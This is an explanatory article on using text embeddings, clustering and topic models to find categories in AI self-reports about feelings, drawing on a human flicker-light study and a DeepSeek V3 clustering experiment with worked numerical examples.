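# Finding categories in AI self-reports with text embeddings and topic models

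## How software groups free-text answers into categories

An AI self-report is a statement that a language model makes about its own states, such as feelings, experience or preferences. Both "I enjoy hard puzzles" and "I have no feelings" are self-reports. Researchers obtain them with an elicitation prompt, a question or instruction that they can give to one model a thousand times or to many models. If the question is open, the result can be a thousand short texts in no particular order.

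Two kinds of software can sort free-text answers into categories. Clustering software groups similar texts without needing pre-assigned labels. A topic model finds recurring themes in a collection of texts and describes each theme by its typical words. With either one, researchers derive the categories from the texts instead of fixing them beforehand, which is called bottom-up discovery.

These categories describe what models say, and no grouping method can show whether a report matches any state inside the model. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a topic model over posts that AI agents had written on a social network for agents. They concluded that what the agents write depends largely on the text in each agent's input at the time (identity files, stored memory and cues from the platform). A cluster of such posts can be a real pattern of speech and still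 come from a shared instruction file.

Open questions can pick up answers that the writers of a fixed list of categories did not expect. If a questionnaire offers the boxes "curiosity", "joy", "unease" and "none", an answer such as "something like a pull towards the next word" has to be recorded under the nearest box or under "other", if there is one. *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (Beauté, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2025) made this argument about people who had sat with closed eyes under flickering light. It argued that the standard questionnaires on altered states of consciousness rely on predefined dimensions and may miss experiences that are unexpected or peculiar to one person. The argument probably applies more strongly to language models, since the people who wrote those questionnaires could at least draw on a long record of human reports.

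Analysts still bring their expectations to open questions, but they do so through the software settings they choose rather than the answer options they write. Readers of the results are less likely to notice these settings.

### The unit of text

The analyst first decides whether to group whole answers, paragraphs or sentences. This matters because most clustering methods put each text in exactly one group, and a long answer often makes several claims. Beauté and colleagues split every report into sentences so that different themes within one report could go into different groups. But splitting also separates a claim from any sentence that qualifies it, such as "That is only a manner of speaking." Models that write longer answers also contribute more sentences, which gives them more weight in the result.

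Leaving answers whole also has a drawback, because embedding models accept texts only up to a certain length. Dube and colleagues give the limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular small model, as 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the end of a longer answer may be left out of the analysis.

From here on, the example is six invented self-reports, each treated as a single unit. The pairs of numbers are also invented and stand in for an embedding model's output.

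| | Self-report | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | A new question makes me curious. | (0.9, 0.1) |
| B | I feel curious about new ideas. | (0.8, 0.3) |
| C | I have no feelings, I process text. | (0.1, 0.9) |
| D | I process text and feel nothing. | (0.2, 0.8) |
| E | I feel curious, but perhaps I only process text. | (0.6, 0.5) |
| F | Please paste the file again. | (−0.2, 0.1) |

### From sentence to vector

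An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts judged similar lie close together. The usual tool for making embeddings goes back to *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). BERT, the language model they started from, does not compute an independent embedding for a sentence, so people who needed one averaged its outputs over the words. Reimers and Gurevych instead ran sentences through two copies of BERT with identical weights and adjusted those weights until the resulting vectors were useful for comparison. They also cited earlier evidence that the training task strongly affects the quality of the embeddings. Texts therefore count as similar when they are alike in the respects that the training rewarded, and nobody designed that training around statements about inner states.

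The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For A and B, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The lengths are √0.82 ≈ 0.906 and √0.73 ≈ 0.854, with a product of about 0.774, so the similarity is about 0.97. For A and C, the numerator is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 and the product of the lengths is 0.82, so the similarity is about 0.22. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Scores can also be negative, as with the stray request F, which scores −0.84 against A. Only direction affects the score, so doubling A to (1.8, 0.2) would change none of these results.

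Real embeddings are longer. The small model with the 256-token limit returns 384 numbers per text, and all-mpnet-base-v2, which Beauté and colleagues used, returns 768. No single number has a readable meaning, so the analyst cannot tell from an embedding which features of the text shaped it.

The analyst's second decision is which embedding model to use. In *BERTopic*, Grootendorst (2022) tested four in an otherwise identical pipeline. Their topic-quality scores ranged only from 0.149 to 0.173 on a collection of newsgroup posts, while on Donald Trump's tweets the oldest model, Doc2Vec, scored well below the others. This suggests that the choice among modern models may have little effect on these scores. But the scores measure whether each topic's keywords belong together, so two models could score equally well and still sort the same answers into different groups.

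### Fewer dimensions

In hundreds of dimensions, the distance from a text to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest, so distances stop being informative. Many pipelines therefore reduce the embeddings to fewer dimensions before clustering. Most of them use UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced.

UMAP works in two phases. It first builds a network. For each text the program finds the n nearest neighbours and gives every one of them a connection strength

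exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

where d is the distance to that neighbour and ρ the distance to the closest neighbour, which therefore gets strength 1. The program sets σ separately for each text, so that the text's strengths add up to log₂ n. A text in a sparse region thus ends up about as well connected as one in a crowd. The strength from one text to another may differ from the strength in the opposite direction, and the program merges two such values a and b into a + b − ab; 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.8. In the second phase the program lays the network out in a few dimensions. Connected texts attract each other, randomly chosen texts repel each other, and the forces weaken until the layout settles.

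The analyst sets the number of neighbours, n, and the number of dimensions to keep. A small n preserves fine detail and tends to split the data into many separate groups. Increasing n shows more of the broad layout but blurs the detail. The analyst also sets the minimum distance between points, which mostly affects how a plot looks.

McInnes and colleagues warned that UMAP's new axes have no meaning of their own and that layouts differ from run to run because the program samples at random. UMAP can also find structure in pure noise. They urged care with fewer than 500 data points, and a study of self-reports may have only a few hundred. In their stability test, a 5% sample gave nearly the same layout as the full data, but the full data had a million points. That result does not show that layouts of a few hundred answers are stable.

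### Drawing the groups

The oldest method in common use is k-means. MacQueen described it in *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations* (1967) as a process for partitioning a population into k sets with low variance within each. In the standard version, the analyst chooses k and the program places k centres. It then assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until nothing changes.

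With k = 2, the best k-means solution for the six vectors puts A, B and E in one cluster and C, D and F in the other. F, the request to paste a file, is grouped with the denials of feeling because k-means must assign every point to one of the two clusters. With k = 3, F gets its own cluster. Neither result is a mistake by the method's own standard. In *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, McInnes and Healy (2017) distinguish partitioning, which forces every point into a group, from clustering in their sense, which looks for subsets that belong together naturally and may leave points out. They add that the analyst seldom knows the right number of groups beforehand, and that the usual aids for finding it are often subjective.

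Their alternative is HDBSCAN, which Campello and colleagues proposed and McInnes and Healy made much faster. It looks for regions where points are dense. Each point gets a core distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour (this k is a density setting, unrelated to the k in k-means). The program treats the separation of two points as the largest of their actual distance and their two core distances, which puts points in sparse regions further from all other points. It then lowers a distance threshold step by step, connecting only points whose separation is within the threshold, and records how the data splits into groups.

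With k = 1, separation in the example equals ordinary distance. At thresholds above 0.81, all six reports form one group. Below 0.81, F separates from the rest. Below 0.50, the other five split into two groups, one with A, B and E and the other with C and D. E separates from A and B at 0.28, A and B separate at 0.22, and C and D separate at 0.14.

A second setting, the minimum cluster size, determines which of these splits count. With a minimum of two, F's departure is just a point falling away, while the split at 0.50 produces two genuine candidates. HDBSCAN scores each candidate by how long its points stay in it, on a scale of density λ, which is 1 divided by the threshold:

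score(C) = Σ (λ at which the point leaves C − λ at which it enters C)

The pair C, D lasts from λ = 2 to λ ≈ 7.07 and scores about 10.1, and the trio scores about 6.5. Together they score 16.6, more than the 11.2 for all six as a single cluster, so the method returns the two groups and marks F as an outlier.

If the analyst raises the minimum cluster size to three, the pair is too small to count and the split disappears. HDBSCAN then finds at most one group, and the denials of feeling no longer form a category. The analyst doesn't have to specify the number of clusters, but setting the minimum size has much of the same effect. In a study of self-reports, the minimum size determines how rare a kind of statement can be and still form its own category.

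### Keywords and names

Clusters come out of these methods as bare lists of texts. BERTopic, the pipeline that Grootendorst assembled from sentence embeddings, UMAP and HDBSCAN, adds a step that finds each cluster's characteristic words. Its starting point is a classic weighting called TF-IDF, which multiplies how often a term occurs in a document by log(N / df), where N is the number of documents and df the number that contain the term. Words that turn up everywhere get little weight. Grootendorst joins all the texts of a cluster into one long document and changes the formula to fit:

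W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / tf(t))

In this formula, called class-based TF-IDF, tf(t, c) is the count of term t in cluster c, tf(t) is its count in all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster.

In the HDBSCAN result, the trio contains 21 words and the pair 13, so A = 17. "Curious" occurs three times, always in the trio, and with natural logarithms its weight there is 3 × log(1 + 17/3) ≈ 5.7. "New" follows with 4.5. "Process" and "text" each occur three times overall, twice in the pair, and get a weight of 3.8 there. But "I" occurs three times in the pair and six times overall, so it ranks first there with 4.0. Function words cause this problem in any small collection, and self-reports use "I" often. Because BERTopic separates the grouping from the keywords, the analyst can remove such words only at the keyword stage and still embed the complete sentences.

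Removing the function words leaves "process", "text", "feelings" and "nothing" as the pair's keywords. Someone who saw only that list might or might not guess that the answers deny having feelings, because the "no" before "feelings" was removed too. Losing negation is a problem well beyond this toy example.

A person or a language model can turn a cluster's keywords into a name. Beauté and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 the leading keywords of each cluster, typically 10 to 15, along with a few excerpts. They found that repeated runs varied in wording ("Imagery" against "Visuals") but not in the idea, and they saw using the model as a way to keep the researcher's subjectivity out of the labels. The agreement between runs shows that the model labels consistently, but not that its labels are right.

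Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, tested cluster names more severely. They used 38,639 Twitter profiles, which resemble self-reports because each answers a general invitation to describe oneself, in at most 160 characters. They made ten clusters with each of three methods and ten more by assigning profiles at random, then asked 39 people, and ChatGPT 39 times, to name all of them. People rated the top words of the random clusters as highly coherent. This is partly because every profile belonged to someone who had just tweeted about Trump, so even a random handful had a political flavour. Answers to a single elicitation prompt also share a theme, so a random group of them will look like a category too. Miller and Alexander recommend comparing any clustering with a random baseline, since creating one takes very little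 effort.

ChatGPT named every cluster made with modern embeddings, including one that most human reviewers left blank. But when the profiles in a cluster shared emojis, it named the cluster after their subject and did not mention the emojis. A language model that labels clusters of self-reports may likewise name a cluster for its content when the reports were grouped by a shared writing habit. A label also doesn't provide a definition with rules for borderline cases, which has to be written separately.

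### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Before embeddings became common, a topic model usually meant latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and each text is a mixture of topics. LDA does not use embeddings or divide texts into separate groups.

Blei and colleagues start from an imaginary recipe for writing a text. Choose its length. Choose its topic proportions at random, say 70% of one topic and 30% of another. Then, for each word, draw a topic according to those proportions and draw a word from that topic. The chance of a given word in a given text is therefore

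p(word | text) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | text)

with the sum running over all topics. If "process" has probability 0.10 in one topic and 0 in the other, and a text is half and half, the chance at each position is 0.05. Fitting the model means running the recipe backwards: given only the words, the software estimates which topics and which proportions would make them most likely. The analyst has to fix the number of topics beforehand.

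LDA ignores word order and treats a word the same way in every context. Beauté and colleagues give the example of "time", which LDA treats the same in "it was different this time" and "I felt a distortion of time". In a chatbot's self-reports, it would likewise treat "feel" the same in "I feel curious" and "feel free to ask". LDA also works less well on short texts, because it learns from which words occur together, and a single sentence contains few of them.

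The table compares the methods on the six reports. The LDA column shows the kind of output to expect from a two-topic run, but six sentences are far too few for a dependable fit.

| | k-means, k = 2 | HDBSCAN (as in BERTopic), minimum size 2 | LDA, two topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cluster 1 | "curious, new" | nearly all "curious" topic |
| B | cluster 1 | "curious, new" | nearly all "curious" topic |
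| C | cluster 2 | "process, text" | nearly all "process" topic |
| D | cluster 2 | "process, text" | mostly "process" topic |
| E | cluster 1 | "curious, new" | a share of each |
| F | cluster 2 | outlier | some mixture of the two |

HDBSCAN handles F better than LDA does, because LDA's proportions must add up to one, so a text about neither topic still gets divided between them. LDA is better for E, which both claims curiosity and casts doubt on the claim, because only a mixture can represent both. Grootendorst lists the assumption of one topic per document first among BERTopic's weaknesses. He suggests a partial fix, which is to use HDBSCAN's membership probabilities as a rough guide to a text's mixture, but the clusters still form as if each text had a single theme.

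BERTopic scores higher than LDA in published comparisons. Its topic coherence, a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly a topic's top words tend to occur together, was 0.166 against LDA's 0.058 on the newsgroup posts and 0.167 against 0.014 on BBC news. But Grootendorst calls such scores no more than an indication, and Miller and Alexander found that coherence hardly tracked their human reviewers' opinions of the clusters. They also found stronger evidence against LDA. Runs that differed only in the random starting point grouped the same profiles quite differently, so a category from a single LDA run may be a product of that starting point.

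Blei and colleagues said little about what a topic is, and only in a footnote. They wrote that they used the word for convenience and made "no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness in describing how words are distributed.

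## A human precedent: topic models of reports from the Dreamachine

The Dreamachine, an immersive installation, ran in the UK's four capital cities in 2022. In its main form, up to 30 visitors at a time lay in a circle with their eyes closed while a white light flickered over them at about 7 to 15 Hz and music played from all sides. This lasted 18 minutes. Such flicker reliably makes people see colourful geometric patterns (simple visual hallucinations). Realistic scenes and faces (complex hallucinations) are less common. Laboratory studies had rarely found broader changes of consciousness. In one earlier study, flicker at 3 and 10 Hz mainly raised people's questionnaire scores for imagery.

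Afterwards visitors could fill in a tablet survey about emotions, sights, sounds, thoughts and bodily sensations, which ended with an empty box under the words "In Dreamachine I experienced…". Beauté and colleagues analysed only what people wrote in that box. About 40,000 people visited, and the analysis included 407 reports, averaging 25 words each. Of these, 315 came from the flicker sessions, called High Sensory, and 92 from Deep Listening, a version with the same soundtrack but coloured lights that did not flicker.

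The team chose the last box so that no specific question would steer the answers, but they acknowledge that the earlier questions may still have steered them.

### From reports to topics

The study has two versions. The 2025 version used the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2. For the April 2026 journal version, the team repeated the analysis with a newer embedding model and different settings.

In the 2026 procedure, Llama 3 first corrected spelling and removed stray formatting, with instructions not to change the meaning. The researchers read a random sample of its output and found no distortions. They then split the reports into sentences with a standard tool and dropped duplicates and sentences of fewer than two words. This left 700 High Sensory sentences and 198 from Deep Listening, which they analysed separately because the two sets differed in size and content. Dropping duplicates does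 little harm here, since two visitors rarely write the same sentence. It would be a mistake with a language model that repeats one sentence in hundreds of answers, because the repetition is part of the finding.

Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which the team picked for its high rank on a public benchmark, turned each sentence into 1,024 numbers. UMAP and HDBSCAN then reduced and grouped these vectors, as in BERTopic. A search program tried 100 combinations of settings for each dataset and gave every combination two scores. One was word coherence, which rates a topic's keywords. The other, embedding coherence, measures how similar the sentences within a topic are:

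C = (1/K) × Σ (average cosine similarity over all pairs of sentences in topic k)

Here K is the number of topics, and the sum runs over all K topics. No combination was best on both scores, so the team identified the best compromises and chose the one with the highest embedding coherence.

| | High Sensory | Deep Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 700 | 198 |
| Dimensions after UMAP | 20 | 7 |
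| Neighbours in UMAP | 26 | 8 |
| Minimum distance in UMAP | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Minimum cluster size | 10 | 10 |
| Density setting in HDBSCAN | 8 | 9 |
| Embedding coherence | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Word coherence | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Topics | 12 | 7 |

The search chooses the settings automatically, but someone still has to choose the score, and Beauté and colleagues concede that this choice is partly subjective. Embedding coherence is also calculated from the same embeddings that produced the clusters, so if the embedding model groups sentences because they share a tone, the score rises just as it would for shared content. The score excludes outliers, so a setting can score better by leaving out sentences that don't fit well in any cluster.

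Llama 3 then named the topics from keywords and sample sentences, as in 2025, but the keywords came from three extraction methods instead of one. The researchers kept its labels unchanged. One label was "Psychedelic Experience and Potential for Trauma Processing", but the sentences the paper quotes from this topic compare the session to LSD and "being on drugs" and do not mention trauma. Beauté and colleagues warn that the model probably fits unfamiliar reports to more common templates from its training data, such as dreams.

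The program built the hierarchy from each topic's centroid, the average position of its sentences in the space that UMAP had produced. It joined the most similar topics first and continued until all of them formed one tree. The psychedelic topic joined the one on therapeutic potential, and the near-death topic then joined that pair. Elsewhere, euphoric spiritual experience paired with disorientation and anxiety.

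These groupings are less trustworthy than the topics, because the tree uses cosine similarity, which depends on where the origin is. UMAP's layout depends only on distances between points, so shifting the whole layout would make it no worse. But adding 10 to every coordinate of the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.995.

### What people reported

The labels in the table are shortened. The last column gives the class in which Beauté and colleagues discuss each topic, if they name one.

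| High Sensory topic | Sentences | Share | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleidoscopic patterns and colours | 191 | 27.3% | simple hallucination |
| Out-of-body and cosmic, dream-like experiences | 125 | 17.9% | complex hallucination, altered state |
| Distortions of time and space | 58 | 8.3% | altered state |
| Calm and peace through music | 54 | 7.7% | |
| Spiritual or meditative experience with euphoria | 40 | 5.7% | altered state |
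| Therapeutic potential | 33 | 4.7% | |
| Nostalgic memories | 29 | 4.1% | complex hallucination |
| Blending of the senses | 27 | 3.9% | |
| Disorientation and anxiety | 24 | 3.4% | |
| Sensitivity to the flashing light | 24 | 3.4% | |
| Psychedelic experience and trauma processing | 14 | 2.0% | altered state |
| Near-death experience and existential reflections | 13 | 1.9% | complex hallucination |
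| Outliers | 68 | 9.7% | |

The largest topic is the one the literature predicted. But the six topics that the paper classes as complex hallucinations or altered states contain 279 sentences, 40% of the total. The altered states are more surprising than the complex hallucinations, because laboratory studies had already found some complex imagery.

It is less clear that the flicker caused them. Apart from 16 outliers, the sentences in the Deep Listening reports fell into seven topics: relaxation through sound (50 sentences), spiritual connection and self-discovery (41), visual impressions behind closed eyes (27), scenes of water (19), out-of-body experience (16), imagery of space and time (15) and the effect of music on the sense of space (14). So visitors wrote about leaving their bodies even when there was no flicker. Beauté and colleagues name other possible influences, including the guided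 meditation beforehand, the installation's name and any conversations visitors had before writing.

They also point out that the psychedelic and near-death topics have no direct equivalent in Deep Listening. That dataset had only 198 sentences, so an equivalent was very unlikely. If Deep Listening visitors had compared their experience to psychedelics at the same 2% rate, they would have written about four such sentences, too few to meet the minimum cluster size of ten.

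The same problem affects the statistical comparison of the two versions. The team matched topics across versions when their centroids had a cosine similarity above 0.85, allowing each topic at most one partner. This gave five shared themes, seven found only in High Sensory and two found only in Deep Listening. A chi-squared test on the sentence counts found a very large difference between the versions (χ² = 343 with 13 degrees of freedom). But a theme without a match is automatically given a count of zero in the other version. For example, the Deep Listening topic on closed-eye visuals was matched to the High Sensory topic on the flashing light, so the 191 High Sensory sentences about kaleidoscopic patterns had no partner. Yet one Deep Listening sentence quoted in the paper describes colours that "made patterns". Beauté and colleagues advise caution with the result because the groups differ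 so much in size, and the matching is another reason for caution.

### How far the checks went

To test whether the topics were stable, the team reran the model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the sentences, and compared the centroids of the new topics with those of the original topics. The average similarity was 0.94 for High Sensory and 0.93 for Deep Listening. The team concluded that the topics reflect robust patterns in the data.

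Similarities between clearly different topics are also high. In the comparison of the two versions, the High Sensory topic on nostalgic memories had a similarity of 0.917 to the Deep Listening topic on spiritual connection. The check also compared only the centres of the topics, and Beauté and colleagues say they expected individual sentences to change topics between runs.

The revision between 2025 and 2026 is a harder test because it changed the embedding model, the settings and some of the sentences. The main subjects remained, with topics on geometric patterns, cosmic journeys, calm, memories and psychedelics in both versions, but the topic sizes were less stable. In 2025 the largest High Sensory topic was "Spiritual Experience", with 113 of 680 sentences, whereas the 2026 topic on spiritual experience has 40 of 700. A topic on lucid dreaming disappeared, and one of its sentences, about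 "dreaming while awake", moved to the out-of-body topic. Readers can therefore take the list of themes fairly seriously, but should not treat the percentages as measurements of how common each experience was.

The team reports no test in which people read the sentences and judged whether each belonged in its topic. They also report no test on held-out data, meaning texts set aside during discovery and used only to test the resulting categories, and they did not test how the method handles denials. They warn that "I did not see patterns" may be grouped with reports of patterns, because the subject is the same, and that a comparison such as "It was like dying" may be grouped with literal descriptions. The problem with denials probably matters little in their data, since the wording "In Dreamachine I experienced…" encourages people to affirm something. But chatbots often deny having feelings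 when asked about them, so the same weakness could undermine the main categories in their self-reports.

The most useful missing check is a comparison of the topics with the same visitors' answers to structured questions about their experience. This would have taken little effort, since the answers had already been collected, but Beauté and colleagues leave it to future work. Other flicker researchers already combine measures in this way. For example, Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld*, used questionnaires to validate what participants had reported by pressing a button.

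### Testing text against an outside measure

*Towards a Latent Space Cartography of Individual Differences in Subjective Experience* (Manuel, Gosselin and colleagues, 2024), a conference study, gives an example of such a comparison. The researchers asked 210 people to describe their experience of 20 pictures. Ten were emotional photographs from a standard set, and ten were cards from the Thematic Apperception Test, which shows ambiguous scenes. Participants later rated the photographs for pleasantness and arousal. The researchers used an OpenAI model to turn the descriptions into embeddings, then trained classifiers to predict the ratings from the embeddings alone.

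They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random case of one class above a random case of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 for pleasantness and 0.625 for arousal. The arousal result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, although they claim in the abstract to predict both accurately. The descriptions also predicted whether people scored high or low on three factors drawn from psychological questionnaires, though less accurately than they predicted pleasantness. The best of these was anxiety, at 0.71.

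The pleasantness result is good evidence that embeddings carry something about how a person felt. But most people find the same photographs pleasant, so a classifier could do well by picking up which photograph a text describes. Manuel and colleagues do not report how well the prediction worked among different people's descriptions of a single picture. They also tested embeddings, not categories. The Dreamachine topics could be tested in a similar way by checking whether people in the anxiety topic also gave more anxious answers in the survey.

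Facts about the writers can also serve as an outside measure, though they are harder to interpret. *A quantitative textual analysis of the subjective effects of ayahuasca* (Cruz, Bienemann and colleagues, 2023) grouped reports from first-time users of this psychedelic brew, some of whom had depression. A cluster about colours and figures, with 22.7% of the text segments, was associated with not having depression, and also with low income, living alone and not using tobacco. The researchers could not rule out that these associations came from how they had sampled participants.

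### When the reporter is a language model

The Dreamachine team knew the frequency, brightness and duration of the light their participants saw, and they had a second group who heard the same music without the flicker. The team asked both groups the same question, so the question could not explain a difference between them. When researchers ask a language model about its feelings, the prompt is usually both the question and the only event to report on, so changing the prompt changes both. Researchers can get closer to the Dreamachine design by giving the model different tasks and then always asking the same question, but nobody understands what a task does to a model as well as vision scientists understand what flicker does to the eye.

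The 407 reports also came from many different people. Beauté and colleagues acknowledge that the reports were not fully independent, because visitors sat together and could talk afterwards, but each visitor still had a separate brain and history. A thousand answers from one model come from a single reporter, and a large cluster among them shows that this model often gives that answer. Collecting ten thousand would estimate the frequency more precisely but would not add a second reporter.

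Independent ratings are the hardest of the three to replace. Even in the study by Manuel and colleagues, the ratings came from the people who had written the descriptions, but they gave the ratings later and in another form, and both were about the photographs. A researcher can ask a model for a number as well as a description, but if both requests are in one conversation, the model can make the number fit the text it has already written. Separate conversations remove that problem, but the number is still a self-report from the same system. A better counterpart might be the model's behavior, such as which of two tasks it picks when it has a free choice. The researcher could then check whether its choices agree with the category that its reports fall into.

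## One thousand answers about feeling from DeepSeek V3

Adam Bricknell used a design close to the Dreamachine one with a language model, keeping the question the same and varying what came before it. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes the study. He wrote it after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, the model that gave him the idea, in May 2025. Anthropic had reported that long conversations between copies of its Claude models often drifted into spiritual themes, a pattern that became known as the "spiritual bliss attractor". An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into and return to after a small push. Bricknell wanted a method for finding any model's attractors, and he asked readers to criticise his first attempt.

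He chose DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because it had fewer guardrails than other models. He used the 1,000 longest conversations in LMSYS, a public dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots, because he assumed that long conversations were more likely to steer the model into unusual states. After each one, he asked DeepSeek V3 to feel into the part of itself that was "most alive right now" and to answer in words or sounds, "in its most raw form". He then converted the answers into vectors with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model and reduced these to 50 dimensions with UMAP.

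Bricknell then used four criteria to decide how many clusters the answers formed, and all four gave five. He read this as a sign that the clusters were "real" and, more tentatively, that they were attractors. He left open whether the answers corresponded to distinct computational states inside the model.

### Four ways to count clusters

The first criterion, DBSCAN, is an older relative of HDBSCAN. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of points. Any text with at least that many texts within the radius, itself included, is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another join the same cluster, along with their neighbours, and the remaining texts are noise. For the six invented reports from the first section, with a minimum of two, a radius of 0.3 puts A, B and E in one cluster and C and D in another, and leaves F as noise. At 0.25, E becomes noise too, and at 0.55 the two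 clusters merge. The number of clusters therefore depends on the radius, and Bricknell does not say in the post how he chose his.

The silhouette score compares two distances for each text:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the text fits its cluster well, and a negative score means it lies closer to another one. The analyst averages the scores for each possible number of clusters, starting at two, and keeps the number with the highest average. In the example without F, report E has a = 0.39 and b = 0.57, which gives 0.31, and the average over all five reports is 0.67. If E gets its own cluster, the average drops to 0.45, because a text alone in its cluster scores zero by convention, so the silhouette score favours two clusters.

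For each pair of clusters, the Davies–Bouldin index adds the two spreads (the average distance of a cluster's members from its centre) and divides the sum by the distance between the centres. The index is the average of each cluster's highest value, and lower is better. For the same five reports, it is 0.30 with two clusters and 0.25 with three, where E is on its own, so three clusters are better by this measure. A cluster of one has no spread, which improves this index but not the silhouette score.

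The last criterion starts from a Gaussian mixture model, which treats every cluster as a bell-shaped cloud and estimates the position, shape and size of each cloud. More clouds always fit the data at least as well, so the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty:

BIC = p × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

In this formula, p is the number of quantities the model estimates, n is the number of texts and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. The analyst keeps the number of clouds with the lowest BIC. In 50 dimensions, a cloud of unrestricted shape needs 50 numbers for its centre, 1,275 for its shape and one for its size. With 1,000 texts, each extra cloud adds 1,326 × 6.9, or about 9,160 points, to the BIC penalty. If the analyst allows only clouds without correlations between dimensions, the penalty per cloud falls to about 700, and the lowest BIC may well occur with more clouds.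 Bricknell does not say which kind of cloud he used.

The silhouette score and the Davies–Bouldin index disagree even about five invented sentences, but all four criteria gave the same number, five, for the DeepSeek answers. This agreement makes it unlikely that the number came from the quirks of one scoring rule.

### Why four matching counts are weak evidence

All four criteria used the same UMAP output, which had 50 numbers per answer. UMAP can widen a small gap between two groups of answers or create one that wasn't there, and that gap would affect all four criteria. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about the shape of the UMAP output but much weaker evidence about the answers. If Bricknell had found five clusters again with a different embedding model, or without reducing the dimensions, that would have been stronger evidence than a fifth criterion.

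Two of the criteria, the silhouette score and the Davies–Bouldin index, also cannot return a single cluster, which is the answer a sceptic would expect. They need at least two clusters to compare, so they return two or more even when the data are one shapeless cloud.

The remedy for both problems is to run the whole procedure on data without clusters. The analyst draws 1,000 random points from one broad cloud with the same average and overall spread as the real embeddings, reduces them with UMAP under the same settings, and applies the four criteria. Repeating this a hundred times shows how often the criteria agree on a number of clusters in structureless data, and with what scores. The analyst has to create the random points before the UMAP step so that the comparison includes any gaps UMAP opens in them. The gap statistic, a standard method for choosing the number of clusters, uses the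 same idea. For each number of clusters, it measures how much more tightly the real data group than structureless data do, and it can indicate that there is only one cluster. Bricknell did not make such a comparison.

He did not test whether the clusters were stable either. The usual way is resampling: draw 80% of the answers at random, repeat everything from UMAP onwards, and see whether the answers end up in the same groups as before. The Dreamachine team's check could not show this, because it compared only topic centres. The adjusted Rand index compares the groupings text by text. It looks at every pair of texts and asks whether the two groupings treat the pair alike:

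ARI = (s − ab/N) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/N)

N is the number of pairs, a is the number that the first grouping places in the same cluster, b is the number that the second does, and s is the number that both do. ab/N is the value of s expected by chance for clusters of these sizes.

Suppose one run divides the six reports into A, B, E and C, D, F, and the next run into A, B and C, D, E, F. Only E, the report that claims curiosity and then doubts it, has moved. Of the 15 pairs of reports, the first run puts 6 together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 are together in both. By chance, we would expect 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs to be together in both, so the adjusted Rand index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32, where 6.5 is the mean of 6 and 7. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The unadjusted Rand index, the share of pairs that both runs treat alike, is 10/15 ≈ 0.67.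 It is higher because it doesn't correct for pairs that match by chance.

A high value would still not prove that the clusters are real. If the answers formed one long, evenly filled cloud, k-means with two clusters would cut it in about the same place every time, and the index would be close to 1. An analyst therefore needs both resampling, which can show that a clustering is unstable, and the comparison with structureless data, which can show that a stable clustering is no better than one found in noise.

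### How the conversation gets into the answer

Bricknell called one of the five clusters "sensual / embodied". He estimated that about 20% of the input conversations were borderline pornographic and wrote that these had produced the cluster. He called another cluster "non-english". When a reader asked about this label, he confirmed that it referred to texts in other languages and agreed that he should have translated them. That cluster probably reflected the language DeepSeek V3 was using rather than a distinct kind of feeling.

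Neither result is surprising. A language model continues the text it is given, and after thousands of words of erotic role-play, a question about what feels most alive will probably get an erotic answer. The LMSYS dataset is also older than DeepSeek V3, so the replies in it came from other chatbots, and the model was answering a question about itself at the end of conversations it had not taken part in. Bricknell lists using conversations generated by the model itself as a possible improvement.

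He also measured how far the conversation determined the cluster. He embedded the input conversations and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict from the embedding of a conversation which of the five clusters the answer would fall into. He trained it on 500 conversations, tested it on the other 500, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The average score was a kappa of 0.505. Kappa corrects the share of correct predictions for chance:

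κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of correct predictions and c is the share to expect by chance. If the five clusters were equally large, c would be 0.2, and a kappa of 0.505 would mean about 60% correct predictions. These tests on held-out data show that the classifier works on conversations it has not seen. They do not test the clusters, because Bricknell had formed those from all 1,000 answers.

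The conversation probably influences the answer more than 0.505 implies. A simple classifier with 500 training examples picks up only part of what a conversation contains, and Bricknell expects better predictions from more data. Some of the remaining variation may be chance, since a model that samples its words at random can give different answers after the same conversation. He could measure this by asking the question several times after each conversation. If repeated answers after the same conversation agreed at a kappa of only 0.6, the classifier would already be predicting most of what can be predicted.

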